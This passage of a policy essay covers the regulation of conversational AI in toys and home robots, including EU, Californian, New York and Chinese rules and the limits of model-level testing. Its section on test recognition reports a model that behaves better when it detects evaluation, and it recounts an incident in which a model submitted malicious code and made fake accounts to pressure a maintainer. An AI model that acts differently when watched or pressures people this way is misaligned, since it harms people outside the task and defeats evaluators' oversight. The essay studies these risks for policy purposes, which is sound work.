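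Physical AI also makes a federal standard or ban more feasible. A burn from a pan that a robot dropped is plainly a physical injury, so the CPSC's doubts about its authority over conversation would not apply. Hospitals would record many of these injuries, so regulators would have better evidence than they have for talking toys.

### One model in thousands of products

When a flaw appears in a model that runs in 2,000 products, a regulator that works product by product has 2,000 cases. A category ban reaches only the products in its category, and a product standard makes many small companies each test the same model. The alternative is to put duties on the company that trains the model.

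Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required suppliers of general-purpose models to document them and tell the companies that build on them what the models can and cannot do. Suppliers of the most powerful models must also test them adversarially, reduce large-scale risks to the public and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A voluntary code of practice lists harmful manipulation among the risks to assess, which is the closest these duties come to covering emotional dependence.

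California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, cover "frontier" models, which are trained with more than 10^26 operations. Large developers must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and must report serious safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Separate incidents that each harmed one child would therefore fall outside the definition, even if the same chatbot caused them in many toys.

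A device maker can learn a fair amount from these laws about a model's general abilities, but very little about how it treats a child. Certifying each version of a model once, on behalf of all device makers, would help fill that gap. Toy makers could do the same with shared software.

The device would still need its own tests, because the same model could be harmless in one robot and able to lift a kettle in another. Anthropic found that a model's ability to control a robot depends heavily on how engineers connect the two. Models mostly failed when they had to drive the joints themselves, but completed real tasks when they supervised a controller already trained to move the robot.

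A safety score for one model doesn't automatically apply to another. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026), Google reported 99.5 percent resistance to jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards) for its Gemini 4 Argon model. A different model moves the robot's arms, so a robot maker could not put that figure on its product's label.

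| What a device maker needs to know | What a model-level test could establish | What to test in the device |
|---|---|---|
| Does it give children dangerous advice? | Replies when the model is told the user's age | Replies with the device's own instructions, memory and filters |
| Does it resist disguised requests? | Refusals in text and simulation | Refusals when the request leads to movement |
| Does it notice that a child is present? | Recognition in sample sounds and images | Recognition in a noisy or dark room |
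| Can it injure someone? | Little | Force, speed, falls and stopping distance |

### Models that recognize a test

All these tests assume that a model behaves the same way in a laboratory as in a home. A capable model may notice that it is being tested and behave better, and this is the main threat to capability standards.

More testing does not solve the problem. Suppose a model recognizes 90 percent of test conversations and never misbehaves in those. If its real failure rate is 1 in 1,000, the laboratory will measure 1 in 10,000, no matter how many conversations it runs. The laboratory could correct the result if it knew how often the model recognized the test, but it usually won't know that.

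A model can also mistake a real situation for a test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July, submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that in later simulated versions of the test, the model often concluded, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. A home robot that mistook a real child for a simulated one could seriously harm the child.

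Newer models behaved better, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether this is because the models were trained better or because they knew they were being tested. If a government institute and the model's developer can't settle this, an ordinary toy-testing laboratory is unlikely to.

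A regulator can still make tests harder to recognize. It could send test conversations to devices already in use, at random times and with real background noise, or replay conversations from families who agreed to share them. It should also compare laboratory results with incident reports, since poor behavior in homes from a device that tested well would be a clear warning. For robots, force limits and independent sensors help because they work even if the model behaves badly. A ban avoids the problem more completely, since an inspector can usually identify a companion bear from its advertising and the way it talks.

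### When every device can talk

The main threat to bans is that the banned category stops being distinct. *Robot-Use Agents* suggests that AI agents may soon be able to use any physical robot and any device connected to the internet. According to the essay, slow responses and uncertain reliability still limit these agents, but engineers will probably overcome both. A list of banned products would then have to grow constantly. If legislators instead banned the function in every device, they would take away speakers, glasses and robots that adults rely on.

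California's definition of a companion chatbot could fit almost any device with a general-purpose model, so the state's ban stays narrow only because it is limited to toys. That limit would become much less effective if children began spending hours talking to other devices, such as household robots.

How soon a category ban loses most of its effect depends on the child's age. Babies and toddlers have their own products, such as cribs, teethers and plush animals, and parents don't need a chatbot in any of them. A 12-year-old uses many of the same devices as an adult. A ban could therefore keep protecting a two-year-old for years after it stops making much difference to a 12-year-old.

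### China's rules for human-like services

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, published draft rules on human-like AI services in December 2025, and the final version took effect on July 15, 2026. The rules apply to services that imitate a human personality and engage people emotionally, rather than to particular types of product, so they should cover such a service whether it runs in an app, a pendant or a toy bear.

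The draft required providers to remind users to take a break after two hours, let them leave easily, and have a person take over if a user threatened suicide. Minors needed a guardian's consent for emotional companionship. The final rules go further and forbid offering minors virtual partners or relatives. In effect, the final rules combine a ban on one function for minors with standards for everyone else.

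The design handles multi-purpose devices and updates better than a toy ban does because its duties apply whenever the service runs. But providers still have to work out which users are minors, and rules about emotional conversation don't prevent physical accidents, such as a robot dropping a pan.

The draft also required a security assessment once a service had 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. A toy company with 50,000 customers would have stayed below both thresholds, even if its model also ran in millions of other devices. The rules protect only the public in mainland China, so a factory in Shenzhen that has to restrict a talking bear for Chinese children can export the same bear without those restrictions, unless the importing country has its own rules.
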